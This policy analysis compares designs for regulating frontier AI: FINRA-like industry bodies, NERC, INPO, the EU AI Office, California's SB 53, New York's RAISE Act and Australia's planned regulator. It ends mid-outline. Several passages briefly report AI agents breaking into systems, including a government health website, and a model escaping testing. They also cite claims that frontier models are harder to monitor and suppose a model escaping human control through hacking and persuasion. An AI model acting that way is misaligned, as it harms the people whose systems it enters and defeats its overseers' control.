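In June 2026, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* proposed an independent regulatory organisation for frontier AI, called FARO. According to Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, FARO would set safety standards, review companies' procedures and oversee audits before release. But Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, describes the audits as voluntary in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (2026), so Google seems to want something weaker than FINRA on this point.

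In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his own plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Under it, developers would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The industry body would update its tests frequently, perhaps every quarter, and eventually include some that developers had not seen, so they could not train their models to pass them. It could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if the danger became serious enough.

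| | Thomas's July version | Google | Hassabis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | A new agency built around CAISI's testing staff | A federal agency | The federal government; no agency named |
| Who pays | Providers of computing power, through a levy | Industry | Mostly industry |
| Board | Elected industry members and an independent majority | Industry and independent members | Includes independent technical experts and open-source representatives |
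| Who has to take part | Every frontier developer | Audits are voluntary | Nobody at first, then every frontier developer |

*US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models*, by Eastland and Cook, reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella praised Hassabis's plan. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei wants to go further and prefers a federal agency that could block a release from its first day.

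Eastland and Cook also revealed a plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop. It would create an independent AI regulator that reports to the SEC, and would give both Wall Street and the AI industry a larger part in setting safety standards. Including banks is a good idea because AI-assisted hacking would hurt them, which gives them a reason to want strict rules, as boiler insurers had. The choice of the SEC is harder to defend. Fortune (2026) describes it as the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations, but Congress has set up similar arrangements under other agencies for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing.

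In July the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the plan and President Trump had not yet seen it. Hassabis hoped to have a body running "before year-end", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). By early December no such body existed, and there was no public sign that the administration had adopted or dropped the Bessent plan.

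The administration has put its effort into voluntary measures instead. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump announced the group after the White House accord. Its head, Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020 and so knows FINRA well, but that is weak evidence that he will copy it. CNA's list of the milestones that officials set with the accord's signatories in December does not include a shared regulator. Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China* quotes Bessent himself telling Congress in September that "we can't let these large labs have regulatory capture", a concern that would apply to an industry-funded regulator.

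### Who would have to join

The most detailed design is in Thomas's *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), which revises his April proposal. Membership would cover any organisation with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. The government supervisor, not the members, would update this threshold and later replace it with a test of what models can do. Members would otherwise be tempted to set the threshold wherever it hurt their competitors most. The supervisor could also designate as a member a company that had plainly organised itself to stay below the threshold.

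Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them. American cloud companies could not offer a foreign model until the body had certified it. If the model's weights were public, the supervisor would keep a register of versions that had passed its tests. Anyone deploying one of these versions would have to declare that they had not weakened its safeguards. Thomas admits that a determined individual could still get hold of an uncertified model. The rules would work better on businesses, which account for most use.

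Thomas proposes separating CAISI's testing work from NIST and building a regulator around it in the Commerce Department to supervise the industry body. He thinks the SEC lacks the technical staff and security clearances to judge whether a model could help with biological or cyber attacks.

### Counting votes on the board

FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who have no material business ties to FINRA's member firms, and 10 industry governors. If all 22 vote and the industry governors oppose a new safety rule, the vote would be tied 11–11 if one public governor joined them, and the rule would be defeated 12–10 if two did.

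Thomas recommends that independent governors outnumber the industry's by two or three. Choosing three instead of two makes little difference, because on a board with 12 independent governors and 9 from the industry, the industry would still need only two independent votes for a majority. To raise that number to four on a board of 22, the split would have to be 14 to 8.

These figures are calculated as if the industry governors vote together, but the governors would often disagree. A rule may cost one developer much more than another, and Thomas expects rivals to want each other inspected. In April he proposed giving each company a seat, but he now wants members to elect the industry governors so that no company is guaranteed its own representative.

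The way he would choose independent governors may matter more than their number. A candidate would need the support of a majority of the sitting independent governors and a majority of the industry governors. On a board like FINRA's, five of the 10 industry governors could therefore block any candidate by withholding their votes. This rule should keep out people who know nothing about AI, but it could also keep out the industry's toughest critics.

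The supervisor could also veto candidates. If it rejected every replacement for two departing public governors, the board would be left with ten public and ten industry governors, and the industry side could block a new rule. Letting governors stay until their replacements take over would prevent this.

### Rules, enforcement and money

Technical staff would write the rules, with help from employees on loan from developers, and the board would approve them. Since members might prefer to write one set of rules and then stop, the supervisor could ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline. If the body failed to produce an adequate one, the supervisor could impose its own. The threat in Thomas's proposal is credible only if the supervisor has enough experts to write a good rule, and CAISI would struggle to employ that many on its present budget.

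To enforce the rules, examiners who work separately from the people who design the tests would check how developers train models, use them internally and monitor them after release. They might find, for example, that a developer gave its researchers a new model before it had passed the required safety tests. If the developer disputed the finding, the two sides would first try to agree on a remedy, such as further tests or closer monitoring. If that failed, the body would hold a formal hearing. The developer could appeal the decision to the board, then to the supervisor and then to a federal court. For serious violations, the supervisor could also act directly by suspending a released model or imposing a large fine.

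Thomas doesn't explain what would happen to the model during these appeals. The Cato Institute article suggests that Congress set deadlines for reviews and decide in advance whether a developer may use a disputed model under temporary safeguards. Without such a rule, a developer could gain months of use from a weak appeal, or lose months because of a mistaken finding.

In April, Thomas wanted developers to pay fees. He now prefers a levy on companies that sell computing power, because they would pass the cost on to their customers and no single developer would provide much of the money. If customers spent $200 billion a year on computing, a 0.1% levy would raise $200 million, 20 times CAISI's budget. Half of that would pay for 100 good AI engineers at Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year each, and the rest could pay for computing. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power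 and develop models, so a few members would still collect much of the money.

The body would need a statute to make membership compulsory and to exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. Thomas proposes that, until Congress passes one, the president use the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement with temporary protection from antitrust claims. The government could also refuse to buy AI from developers that ignored the body's standards.

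### Trump v. Slaughter

A recent Supreme Court decision has made a private regulator look more attractive to people who worry about political interference. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), although the law let him remove commissioners only for specific reasons. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that this restriction was unconstitutional, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). It overruled its 1935 decision upholding the restriction. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that not every office Congress creates has executive power, but his examples were federal courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

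Thomas concludes that Congress can no longer make an AI agency independent of the president. But Congress could leave much of the work to a private nonprofit whose board alone could remove its governors. They would serve staggered terms of more than four years, so a new president could not replace them all. Collin Burns was CAISI's director for only four days, which makes political interference a practical concern.

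The president would still have a lot of influence, because he could dismiss the head of the supervising agency, who could veto governors, reject the budget and send back rules. Thomas would require the supervisor to give reasons and let courts review them, which would slow a hostile administration but might not stop it.

The decision also helps opponents of self-regulation. Morgan (2026), in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI*, argues that FINRA enforces federal law even though its leaders aren't appointed the way the Constitution requires for government officers. He reasons that if the president must control those who exercise executive power, Congress can't avoid that requirement by giving the power to a private company. Morgan works for the Washington Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that has made the same argument in court.

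The Supreme Court considered a related question in 2010, in a case about the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. The board is formally a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members. The Court treated them as government officers and struck down part of their protection from dismissal. The SEC does not appoint FINRA's governors. An AI body whose supervisor chose its board would therefore be easier to challenge in court than one whose supervisor could only veto candidates.

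### Limits on giving power to private bodies

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, Congress can't give private parties the power to regulate others without government control. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers set wages and hours that bound their competitors. Four years later it upheld a new coal law, under which producers helped propose prices but a government commission decided them.

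The same doctrine was applied again to the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress created in 2020 to write safety and anti-doping rules. The FTC supervised it but could only approve or reject its rules. A federal appeals court found this arrangement unconstitutional in November 2022, and the next month Congress gave the FTC power to change the rules. Challenges to the authority's enforcement powers continued. An AI supervisor would probably need the same power to change rules, though Thomas would limit that power to the subjects assigned to the body.

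Punishment raises a similar difficulty. In a case described in the Cato Institute article, a federal appeals court made a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably could not expel the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Blocking a developer's main model could damage the developer as much as expulsion damages a broker, so an AI body should expect to need quick government approval before a ban takes effect.

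The article instead proposes several private bodies, each testing for one kind of risk under an agency that already knows the subject, such as the Department of Health and Human Services for biology. CAISI would set a common minimum. The private bodies could compel disclosure, impose penalties or suspend a model only if the government promptly reviewed their decisions. This design is legally safer, but somebody would still have to look for dangers that don't fit one agency's subject. For example, a model that escapes human control might use hacking and persuasion together.

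### Separating standards from testing

*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (July 2026) sets out five problems that the FINRA proposals left unresolved. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy wrote it for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, and two of them had been senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and NIST.

Industry funding is the most familiar of these problems, and they compare it to the payment of credit-rating agencies before 2008. They want to separate three functions that FINRA-style proposals tend to combine:

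- People who define what "safe" and "tested" mean would accept no money from AI companies.
- AI companies would pay for shared testing tools, through an engineering body such as MLCommons.
- Public-interest institutions would run the tests. For example, the research organisation RAND could bring its experience with classified work, and the Center for Democracy and Technology its knowledge of civil rights.

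This would stop a developer from using its fees to influence the definition of safety, but it would require a neutral source of funding. If Congress provided the money, the standards would depend on yearly budgets, which Thomas hopes to avoid. The separation would also mean losing some of the industry knowledge that makes self-regulation attractive.

The proposed body would have a bigger problem with secrecy than FINRA has ever had. Its early access to every leading model would make it an obvious target for spies, and its findings might help someone build a weapon. Nguyen and colleagues propose that it publish general ratings, give confidential findings to the developer and classify the dangerous details. They want these categories in place from the first day, because officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set limits. Intelligence staff could help improve the tests but would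 not write them.

They also doubt that allies would accept standards from an American body funded by American companies, and would reserve seats for allied governments and public-interest groups. These seats are compatible with Thomas's plan, which gives foreign companies no vote, because a seat for the Japanese government need not give Japanese companies a say in enforcement.

Nguyen and colleagues propose that developers make a single commitment, lasting several years, to provide both money and access to their models, including models they use only internally. This would prevent a developer from continuing to pay while quietly withholding its latest model. Compulsory membership would solve this problem more directly, but developers could make the commitment before Congress acts.

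Measurement is the hardest problem, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a frontier model is safe. Nguyen and colleagues would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of a model's score on a single day, and would label early results as provisional. This is more honest than certifying that a model is safe, but the PIP case suggests that the body should also keep testing the models themselves, even with imperfect tests.

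### FINRA's record

FINRA has real power over its members. In 2021 it made the trading app Robinhood pay about $70 million in fines and compensation for failings that included misleading customers and not preventing outages. But its penalties have not eliminated misconduct. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found in 2019 that 7% of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that about a third of these were repeat offenders.

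Its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, also missed a problem that benefited many of its leading members. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq market almost never quoted many popular shares in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at a quarter of a dollar or more, which cost investors money. The SEC found that the association had failed to police its market, and required it to give the public more seats on its board.

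Board seats did not prevent the next failure, Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud, which collapsed in 2008. Madoff ran a member firm and had earlier chaired Nasdaq. FINRA had limited authority over his investment advice business, where the fraud took place, but a review it commissioned found that its examiners had missed signs worth investigating. The SEC also missed the fraud, despite receiving detailed warnings.

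Thomas argues, correctly, that a fraudster can hide among thousands of brokers more easily than among perhaps a dozen AI developers. But each developer would also make up a much larger share of the industry the body oversees. FINRA can expel a small broker without harming the market, whereas an AI body that suspended one developer might cut off millions of customers.

### NERC before and after 2007

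The electricity industry founded the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) in 1968, after a blackout that left about 30 million people without power. For almost 40 years, its standards were voluntary. On 14 August 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and a software fault had disabled the local utility's alarms. The failure spread across eight states and Ontario and cut off power to about 50 million people. American and Canadian investigators found that the utility and others had violated NERC's standards, but NERC could not fine them. The investigators' first recommendation was to make the standards compulsory.

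Congress authorized binding standards in 2005. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) became NERC's supervisor, and the first binding standards took effect in June 2007, with fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation. In 2019 NERC fined a company that the press identified as Duke Energy $10 million for 127 violations of its security rules. North America has not had another blackout as large as the one in 2003. This is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that binding standards work, because such blackouts were also rare under voluntary standards.

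NERC can work quickly when its supervisor sets a deadline. In 2013 gunmen damaged transformers at a substation near San Jose, California. In March 2014, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose a standard for physical security, and NERC met the deadline.

It has been much slower without that pressure. After a freeze in 2011 shut down power plants in Texas, staff from FERC and NERC recommended better preparation for cold weather, but NERC issued only voluntary guidance. In February 2021 another freeze cut off power to more than 4.5 million Texas homes and businesses, and over 200 people died. Compulsory cold-weather standards took effect in 2023, 12 years after the first warning.

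NERC's trustees are independent of the industry, so industry control of the board does not explain this delay. Industry representatives vote on draft standards before the trustees see them, and a draft normally needs two-thirds support. An AI body with an independent board could have the same weakness if its members could vote down rules before the board saw them. Thomas's deadline for the supervisor's requests is therefore one of the most useful parts of his design.

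### Why nuclear operators listened to INPO

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO has no legal authority over them. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends two weeks observing a plant's operations. INPO then gives the plant a confidential rating from 1 to 5, where 1 is the best.

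INPO has relied on other operators to put pressure on the worst performers. Its president has discussed the ratings with the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, where the head of a badly rated plant had to face the others. The other executives cared because another serious accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. Federal law also makes operators share the cost of an accident at any plant. Thomas notes that private insurers cover only $500 million, and every operator has to contribute to damages beyond that.

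Insurance gave INPO a second means of enforcement. The operators jointly own an insurer that covers damage to their plants. It requires INPO membership and considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more each year even if nothing goes wrong.

Peer pressure sometimes worked only when the government stepped in. INPO privately criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then told the owner that its improvement plan was inadequate, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

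American reactors have since become far more reliable. They produced less than 60% of their potential output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, and emergency shutdowns became much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the government also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had a financial reason to keep their plants running.

| | FINRA | NERC since 2007 | INPO |
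|---|---|---|---|
| What can it see? | Members' records and staff | Operators' records and facilities | Plants at work, with help from other operators' staff |
| What can it decide? | Rules, fines and bans | Standards and fines | Ratings and recommendations |
| Who appoints and pays it? | Members elect part of the board; industry fees | Industry and consumer representatives elect independent trustees; electricity customers pay | Nuclear operators |
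| What follows if a company disobeys? | Fines or loss of the right to trade | Fines | Pressure from peers, higher premiums |
| Do staff and speed match? | Large staff; rules often take months | Expert staff; standards can take years | Expert staff; visits about every two years |

AI developers have less reason than nuclear operators to correct one another. A serious accident could bring restrictions on all of them, but it might also drive the responsible company's customers to its rivals. Nuclear operators in the 1980s mostly sold electricity in separate regions, so they could let each other's engineers into their plants without losing business. If AI developers did the same, the visiting engineers would learn a competitor's valuable secrets.

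Congress could create a shared financial interest by making each developer liable for part of any disaster caused by another member's model. If each of six developers had to contribute up to $5 billion, they would all want proof that the others' safeguards worked. To protect trade secrets, the body's own staff could collect that proof and give members only a rating. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, which encourages frankness but also prevents the public from seeing which plants are badly run. An AI body would therefore have to send its full findings to the government supervisor.

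## Regulators that require disclosure and impose penalties

A government can also supervise developers itself without approving each model. Europe regulates toy makers this way. A company may sell a new toy without asking permission, but it has to assess the dangers first and keep a file of its safety tests. If a part comes loose and chokes a child, officials can demand the file, order a recall and fine the company.

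A disclosure regulator for AI similarly lets developers train and release models without permission, but they must assess the risks, publish or file certain documents and answer the regulator's questions. The European Union and California already have such laws, New York has passed one, and Australia is planning another. The European Commission's AI Office has the widest powers.

### Which models the EU covers

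The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based. The Commission's guidelines generally count a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ computing operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches that level or the company learns that it will. The company can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate an unusually capable model below that level as having systemic risk.

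According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with systemic risk also have heavier duties, set out in the Code of Practice, which most leading Western developers have signed. EUbusiness reports that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The later deadline matters little for frontier models, because developers replace them within months.

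### How the AI Office can intervene

The Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three that it could use in turn if it suspected that a model gives useful help with making a dangerous virus.

1. **Asking for information.** The Office sends the provider a formal request for its test results and safety documents, with a deadline.
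2. **Evaluating the model.** If the answers are insufficient, or the Office's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access to the model and its source code.
3. **Ordering measures.** The Commission can order the provider to comply with the Act or add safeguards. In the most extreme case it can restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it.

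The Office can open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the second or third step. If the provider offers to fix the problem, the Commission can make that commitment legally binding and close the matter. This could produce a safeguard much faster than a court case, though a provider could use the talks to delay. The Commission can order new safeguards only after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, so the third step may be slow too.

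The Office can learn about problems from people as well as documents. According to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), the Commission can interview a company's staff during an investigation. It has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A former employee might use it to report that a company had left bad results out of its filing, which no one could tell from the filing alone.

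### Calculating a fine

The Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose AI models that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, gives false or incomplete information, disobeys an order or refuses access for an evaluation. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

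A developer with a turnover of €20 billion last year could be fined up to €600 million, which is 3% of that turnover. The €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission sets the fine according to how serious the violation was and how long it lasted. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The company can challenge the fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

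Basing the maximum fine on the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. If this developer now earns €40 billion a year, its maximum fine equals about five and a half days of revenue. If Europe provides a fifth of that revenue, a year's exclusion from the European market would cost the developer €8 billion in sales, more than 13 times the maximum fine. But the Commission would probably hesitate to order exclusion, because European companies and hospitals that had come to depend on the model would lose access to it.

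### The first four months of enforcement

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the Office asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor their models after release. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of informal talks with the Office.

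OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their agents' break-ins before the public learned of them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The EU AI Office later decided that the documents the companies had volunteered were not enough and sent them formal requests, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

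Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked both companies for more information about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. But by early December there was no public record of the Office carrying out a compulsory evaluation, ordering a measure or fining a model provider.

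The incidents also raised the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes from testing (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so a developer could argue that it doesn't apply to an unreleased model. The Commission could reply that the Act also requires providers of the most advanced models to assess systemic risks arising from their development. If the developer's argument prevailed, the Office could not fine a company for losing control of an unreleased model in its own laboratory.

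### Staff and political pressure

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) cites a Commission official who said the Office had 145 employees in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a report by the research group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

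The Office can also call on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, but its two most relevant teams together are smaller than the technical staff of Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no enforcement duties. The Office supervises AI products when the same company made the underlying model, so the same people may have to deal with a misleading chatbot and a model that can attack power grids. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told Soares that the Office's staff should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models.

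The Commission is publicly funded and can investigate developers without their permission, but it faces pressure from Washington. When it fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. Nearly all the leading Western developers are American, so any large AI fine could start a trade dispute.

Even without such pressure, the Commission may move slowly. It opened a case against the social network X in December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law for online platforms, and imposed the first fine two years later. If an AI case took as long, the developer would probably have replaced the model several times before being fined.

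### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act, which was also stricter than SB 53, in June 2025. That version would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. They removed the ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

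| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who has the full duties? | Developers with a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| What must they publish? | A safety framework, and a report with each new model | Much the same |
| What must they file? | Summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months | Similar summaries, and a statement identifying the company's owners |
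| Who receives the filings? | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Who can sue? | The attorney general | The attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Both laws also require developers to report serious safety incidents. SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It protects employees who report such risks and forbids developers from making materially false statements about those risks.

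SB 53 handles internal use better than the EU's system does, because California receives regular summaries of the dangers, whereas the Code of Practice requires a report only for a model going on the market. New York's office has an advantage over California's because it can write more detailed rules and charge large developers for its costs. However, neither state authorizes an agency to test a model or order it off the market. If a company honestly reports that its model is dangerous and promises little protection, the attorney general may have no grounds to sue.

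### Australia's proposed regulator

The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would create an AI safety regulator, after an OpenAI agent entered a government health website in June. Andrew Charlton, an assistant minister, had already set out the government's reasoning in a speech on 8 October. According to *Австралия пойдёт по пути техники безопасности* (2026), a Russian account of the speech, he argued that voluntary codes are too weak when companies compete hard, and that detailed rules go out of date with each generation of models. He preferred to set a standard for how companies manage risk and let them find and control the particular dangers, as workplace safety law does.

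Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the proposed duties. Frontier developers that want to operate in Australia would have to:

- keep their models secure throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish their safety frameworks;
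- adapt when the government updates its standards.

Compulsory evaluation in Australia would go further than California's or New York's requirements. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that Australia's AI Safety Institute would do the testing and that the regulator could impose "significant penalties". The chief executive of the Australian Computer Society asked where the government would find people able to do this work.

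The government also accepted a recommendation to consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". A company would commit the offence if its model did serious harm and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Australia has had a similar offence for foreign bribery since 2024. Prosecutors do not have to show that the company's leaders knew about the bribe, and the company has a defence if it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. An AI offence of this kind would stop developers from escaping punishment by saying that nobody told the model to misbehave. Courts would still have to decide which steps are reasonable for a technology that its makers don't fully understand.

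In mid-November the government was still writing the legislation (Mayger, 2026, *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies*) and had published no draft, computing threshold or starting date. Australia is also a small market, so a developer that found the rules too expensive could stop selling there. That would keep its product out of the country but would not stop its agents from attacking Australian websites.

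### Why disclosure and fines may not be enough

The regulator learns most of what it knows from the company, which can mislead it. For years, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. Researchers at West Virginia University discovered the higher emissions by driving the cars on ordinary roads. An AI developer could also mislead officials, for instance by stopping its tests before the model reached a worrying score.

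Uuk reports that several civil society groups warned EU leaders in November that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. The groups want officials to be able to verify, for example, how much computing power a company used and how its model scored in tests. The Commission is already building secure environments where it can test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

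Penalties are also small compared with what a developer can earn by breaking the rules. A company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million, the maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53, in about 13 minutes. Even the European fine may be too low. Suppose the developer in the earlier example expects half of its €40 billion in revenue to come from a new model, and proper testing would delay the release by a month. The delay would cost it about €1.7 billion in sales, nearly three times its maximum fine. The real loss would be smaller, because some customers would buy later instead and the company would save some costs by waiting. But the company may also expect to escape punishment, which makes breaking the rules more attractive.

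A fine can't undo a catastrophe, and a company can't pay more than it owns. If a model could cause €1 trillion in damage, a €600 million fine is therefore a much weaker deterrent than the harm would justify. Recalling the model would not help either if the developer has published its weights. The European Commission can act on a serious risk before anyone gets hurt, but only if it finds out in time. The Code of Practice lets a provider deliver its report on the day the model goes on sale, before officials have had time to read it.

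Finally, a company can lower its risk of penalties by keeping its framework vague. Under SB 53, a developer breaks the law if it doesn't follow its own published framework, so each clear promise is one the attorney general could sue it for breaking. This may help explain why Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California instead of submitting its scaling policy.

OpenAI's framework has already led to a dispute of this kind. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. The group argued that OpenAI's framework required protection against misalignment for any model with High cyber capability, and that this model lacked that protection. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the requirement covered only models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI had written the wording itself,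 and a regulator that could demand clearer wording in advance would have prevented the dispute.

### What disclosure makes possible

Supporters of disclosure can accept all these objections and still defend it as a first step. Officials can't write a good rule about safeguards until they know which safeguards exist, what they cost and how often they fail. Regular filings would let them compare companies and notice, for instance, that one tests for a danger the others ignore. Even voluntary risk reports have been useful; according to thezvi, they often contain facts that are embarrassing for the developers or very alarming.

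American pollution law offers some evidence for this view. In 1986 Congress required factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released. The law did not limit the releases, but the reported amounts fell by almost half in about a decade as newspapers and neighbours asked questions. But when Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the reports with government air monitor readings in 2006, they found that, for some chemicals, measured pollution had fallen much less than the factories claimed. Disclosure seems to change behaviour, and it works better when somebody takes independent measurements.

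State AI laws have started to move in this direction. Illinois required audits less than a year after California required disclosure, and California has since decided to approve AI auditors. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that such laws assume a public body with deep technical and legal knowledge, which the United States lacks. They want Congress to create an expert agency that would enforce safety testing and deal with competition and data protection. Their objection applies less to the EU, where the AI Office already collects the filings and could use what it learns to demand more.

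Disclosure is therefore worth requiring, but it is a poor substitute for prevention if developers build dangerous models before officials have learned enough to write stricter rules.

### Should federal law override the states?

Congress can override, or "preempt", state laws, and AI companies and legislators disagree about whether it should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a proposal that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years without replacing their rules with federal ones. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. His order could not cancel those laws by itself, and Congress has not passed a statute that would.

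Supporters of preemption argue that a developer releases the same model everywhere, so fifty sets of rules would waste effort and let the strictest state set the rules for the whole country. A federal agency would also have access to classified information that no state has. These concerns are reasonable, but state laws have placed only a small burden on frontier developers so far. California, New York and Illinois use the same computing and revenue thresholds, and a company can meet much of one law with documents it prepared for another.

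Their opponents want federal law to be a floor that states may exceed. If Congress required developers to publish safety frameworks, for example, Illinois could still require audits under a floor, but a ceiling would end them. Amodei wrote in November that any federal bill should be "primarily" a floor and should not weaken companies' liability for harm. thezvi agrees for frontier safety, but would accept more preemption on issues like deepfakes and content labels.

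Anthropic privately shared a draft bill with lawmakers, and the draft then leaked. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, it would override state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check them. It would also let the government block a dangerous model, but under conditions so strict that critics doubted the government would ever use this power. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of the draft. The draft was hard to reconcile with Amodei's public position, and it shows why the details of a preemption clause matter more than a company's stated support for regulation.

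Mortgage lending shows the risk of giving up state rules too early. In 2004 a federal regulator exempted national banks from state laws against abusive lending. Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar later found that these banks responded by making more risky loans in the states that had such laws. Federal control of aviation safety has worked much better, because the Federal Aviation Administration has detailed rules and the staff to enforce them. No American agency has comparable rules or staff for AI, so Congress would be wise to leave state AI laws in place at least until one does.

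The November 2026 elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress, partly because voters were worried about AI and data centres. Trump can still veto an AI bill that lets states set stricter rules, and the new Congress is unlikely to pass one that does nothing but override state laws.

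## Government approval before training or release

An approval regime forbids a company to train or release a model until a public authority permits it, whereas disclosure laws let the company proceed unless an official intervenes. The United States already requires such approval for new drugs, aircraft and nuclear reactors, and some researchers, legislators and AI executives want to extend the requirement to frontier models.

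*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) defines "approval regulation" as compulsory testing combined with a government veto that depends on the results. A company tests more thoroughly when it needs the agency's consent, and the agency can insist on good methods because it has to base its decision on the results.

### From application to withdrawal

Suppose a developer wants to release a model that is much better at hacking than its predecessor. Under a typical approval regime, the process would have six steps:

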